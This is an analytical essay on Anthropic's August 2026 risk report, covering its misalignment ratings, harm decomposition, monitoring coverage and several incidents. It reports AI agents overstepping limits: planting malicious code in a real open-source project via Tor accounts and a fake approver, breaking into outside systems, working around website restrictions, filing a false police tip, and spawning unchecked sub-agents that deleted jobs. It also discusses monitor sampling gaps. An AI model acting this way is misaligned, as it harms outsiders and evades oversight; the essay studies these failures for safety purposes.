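Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came out on the 14th and covers events up to 15 July. It focuses on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic now calls the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and again lists eight pathways.

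| Report | Main models | Pathways | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Model 2 | 8 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still thought its formal arguments probably supported "very low".

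The size of the change is hard to judge because the ratings are words without numbers. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its safety document for Mythos 5, whose summary described the alignment risk as "low" while the body described it as "very low". Seven weeks later, "low" became the official rating for the same model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi mentions knowing of no strict definition that separates the ratings and leans toward a rating of "medium".

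Outsiders had only a limited chance to check the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument but not the underlying transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

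### Dividing up the expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The August report divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into parts that Anthropic can argue about separately. In simplified notation, the total is

*H* = *L* + *U* + *E*.

*L* is the harm that would come through the eight listed pathways, and *U* is the harm that would come through any other pathway. Both cover only harm from misalignment that nobody caused on purpose. *E* is the harm from misalignment that a person or an AI engineered, for example by poisoning the training data. All three count only the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

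Most of the argument concerns *L*, which Anthropic divides further by whether the misalignment is already known and whether it is "pervasive" (appearing across a wide range of situations) or context-dependent. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would get past the safeguards.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Chance that safeguards prevent the harm |
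|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

These judgments depend heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. If the claim is wrong, clean test results and a lack of monitoring alerts would not be good evidence that a model is safe. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too.

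Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient" for *U* and that the risk is low for *E*. If the risk for *E* alone is low, the total must be at least low and cannot be "very low", because a sum of harms cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic may have been using the words loosely, and readers could have checked this if it had given numbers.

Anthropic also argues that few people would want to engineer misalignment that leads to a catastrophe. But someone who tampers with a model for a smaller purpose, such as getting it to favor a product, could cause far more damage than they intended.

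### Can anyone estimate the unlisted share?

*U* matters more as Anthropic gets better at dealing with *L*. Suppose the eight pathways account for 90 percent of the expected harm before safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 99 percent of that harm but only half of the harm from other pathways. The unlisted pathways would then account for about 85 percent of the remaining harm, and the overall rating would depend mostly on the part of the analysis with the least evidence.

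Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate how many threats are missing from two teams' lists. In the 2019 automotive study, one team found 12 correct threats, the other found 13, and six were on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 26 (12 × 13 / 6). The teams found 19 between them, so by this estimate they both missed about seven threats, or 27 percent of the total.

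This method would probably give too low a figure for Anthropic's pathways. It assumes the two teams work independently, but people who study misaligned AI probably share blind spots, and the published threat lists may have gaps in common for the same reason. The method also counts all pathways equally, though a single missing one could account for more harm than the other eight combined.

Records of past catastrophes would be better evidence than smaller incidents, but misaligned AI has not caused any catastrophes. Most of the incidents described below fit none of the eight pathways. That doesn't mean most catastrophic harm would come from outside the list, because Anthropic chose the pathways for their severity, not their frequency.

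I therefore see no defensible way to estimate the unlisted share. Anthropic's best defense is that the list does not have to be complete. In April it called its pathways "sufficiently representative" of the risks it meant to cover, and safeguards that work against representative examples may also work against similar threats. thezvi objects that success against the eight pathways would be good evidence only if they resembled a held-out test that nobody had considered while designing the safeguards. Anthropic had considered all eight. It could get closer to such a test by asking outsiders to write new pathways in secret and then checking whether its existing safeguards would stop them.

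### An attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran something like that test without planning to. Between 25 and 28 July, it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

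According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that such actions occurred in ten of 122 runs across all the models, with Mythos 5 taking 17 separate actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking two.

In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for its target by keyword and wrongly settled on a real open-source project. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to avoid the sign-up checks. It then offered the project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to make it seem that someone else had approved the change. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

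The agent may have started with a mistake about which project was its target, but that does not explain the rest of its behavior. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when AISI asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside a test.

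The attack resembles the third pathway, backdoors for future misaligned models, only in that it involved hidden code in a software project. The agent was apparently trying to finish its exercise, not help a later model. The government pathway does not fit either, because although AISI belongs to a major government, the agent did not interfere with its decisions and instead targeted an outsider. The February and April documents exclude the attack both because the harm was far below a catastrophe and because the victim was not the organization using the model, so its grade is "excluded from scope".

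April's description of a model that works around obstacles to finish a task fits the attack much better than any of the pathways. An engineer who had read that description would have had good reason to keep Mythos 5 off the internet during a hacking test.

### Break-ins, government websites and a police tip

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

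This makes the break-ins weaker evidence of misalignment than the AISI attack, since a model that believed what it was told had no reason to think real people would suffer. The break-ins were also much rarer. Anthropic found three of the four by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five. An average over many tests can therefore be a very poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular one.

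On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Fortune and The Business Times reported on one of these cases. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

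None of the pathways in the risk reports covers a false tip to the police. The tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but it could hardly have contributed to a global catastrophe. It also came from one of Anthropic's smaller models, while the risk reports concentrate on the most capable ones. That focus makes sense for sabotage that requires great skill, but sending the tip only required filling in a web form.

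*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an incident within Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm it, because neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents were monitored.

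| Event | Closest pathway | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project | Code backdoors, in method only | Excluded from scope |
| Claude models enter four outside systems | None | Excluded from scope |
| Claude works around restrictions on real websites | None | Excluded from scope |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | None | Excluded from scope |
| An agent deletes jobs on Anthropic's cluster | Undermining research, if the jobs mattered to safety | Broad category only in February, excluded from scope in April |

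The deleted jobs received two different grades because Anthropic stopped counting honest mistakes between the first and the second. The change is defensible, since a threat model about a model's goals is clearer if it doesn't include every mistake. But Anthropic could not tell afterwards whether the deletion was a mistake. Without a record of the agent's reasoning, a rule that excludes mistakes also excludes any misaligned action that looks like one.

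### How long Anthropic took to notice

These events were small, which is a good reason not to treat them as evidence that the reports' predictions about catastrophe failed. They are stronger evidence against the reports' assumptions about detection, which matter however severe the harm is.

One of the four break-ins happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, about six months after rating that model's sabotage risk as very low in its February report. Finding it earlier might not have changed the rating, because the agent thought it was in a simulation. But Anthropic had based the rating partly on the absence of warning signs, and it had missed this possible one.

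Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about how often such break-ins happen, but the evidence comes from a search after the fact, not from the monitoring that was supposed to catch them.

In the August report, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that its monitors would catch at least one. The chance of catching one depends on how much of the models' activity the monitors read. They sample 25 percent of potentially harmful tool calls by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. Suppose a monitor recognizes every bad action it reads, and a model makes ten attempts. The chance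 of catching at least one is 94 percent if the monitor samples 25 percent of the traffic, and 2 percent if it samples 0.2 percent. At the lower rate, the model would need to make about 350 attempts before the monitor had a 50 percent chance of catching one.

Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology questions were switched off for about 50,000 contractors who rate Claude's answers. The same setting also stopped Anthropic from logging what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the surviving transcripts and found no worrying misuse, but thezvi points out that it retrospectively raised its February risk rating for that category of weapons from "very low" to "low", because nobody had known about the incident when the original rating was made.

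### Whether hacking needs its own chapter

The risk reports do not give offensive hacking its own rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* finds this strange, because hacking was "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document". It influenced the misalignment rating and the sections on monitoring and data retention, yet it has no chapter, rating or threshold. thezvi also finds the omission odd, but grants that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own to be included.

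Anthropic limits the scope of its risk reports on grounds of severity. They cover only a few catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other dangers to its usage policy, its research teams and the safety documents it publishes with each model. The scope can change, since Anthropic revised the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs the reports, four times between late February and early July.

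Anthropic has acted on the risk of hacking even though its reports leave it out. After tests showed how well its Mythos models could hack, Anthropic limited access to them and started Project Glasswing, which uses them to help secure critical software. It released the same underlying model to the public, under the name Fable 5, only once it had stronger filters. Including a chapter on hacking in the reports might not have led to stricter measures.

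A chapter on hacking might not have helped with the AISI attack either. The chapters on chemical and biological weapons are about people who use Claude to get such weapons. A similar chapter on hacking would be about criminals and hostile states that use Claude to hack, but nobody asked Mythos 5 to attack the software project. The false police tip did not require any hacking.

A better addition would be a ninth pathway, for agents that harm outsiders while trying to complete an assigned task. It would cover the AISI attack, the police tip, and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Anthropic raised its rating in response to the AISI attack, so it already treats small incidents as evidence about large risks. That is a reason to include these harms even if Anthropic considers them too small for a report on catastrophes. The harms may also grow. If hundreds of agents planted malicious code in widely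 used software at the same time, the damage could spread to many of the systems that depend on it, even if every agent was only trying to pass a test.
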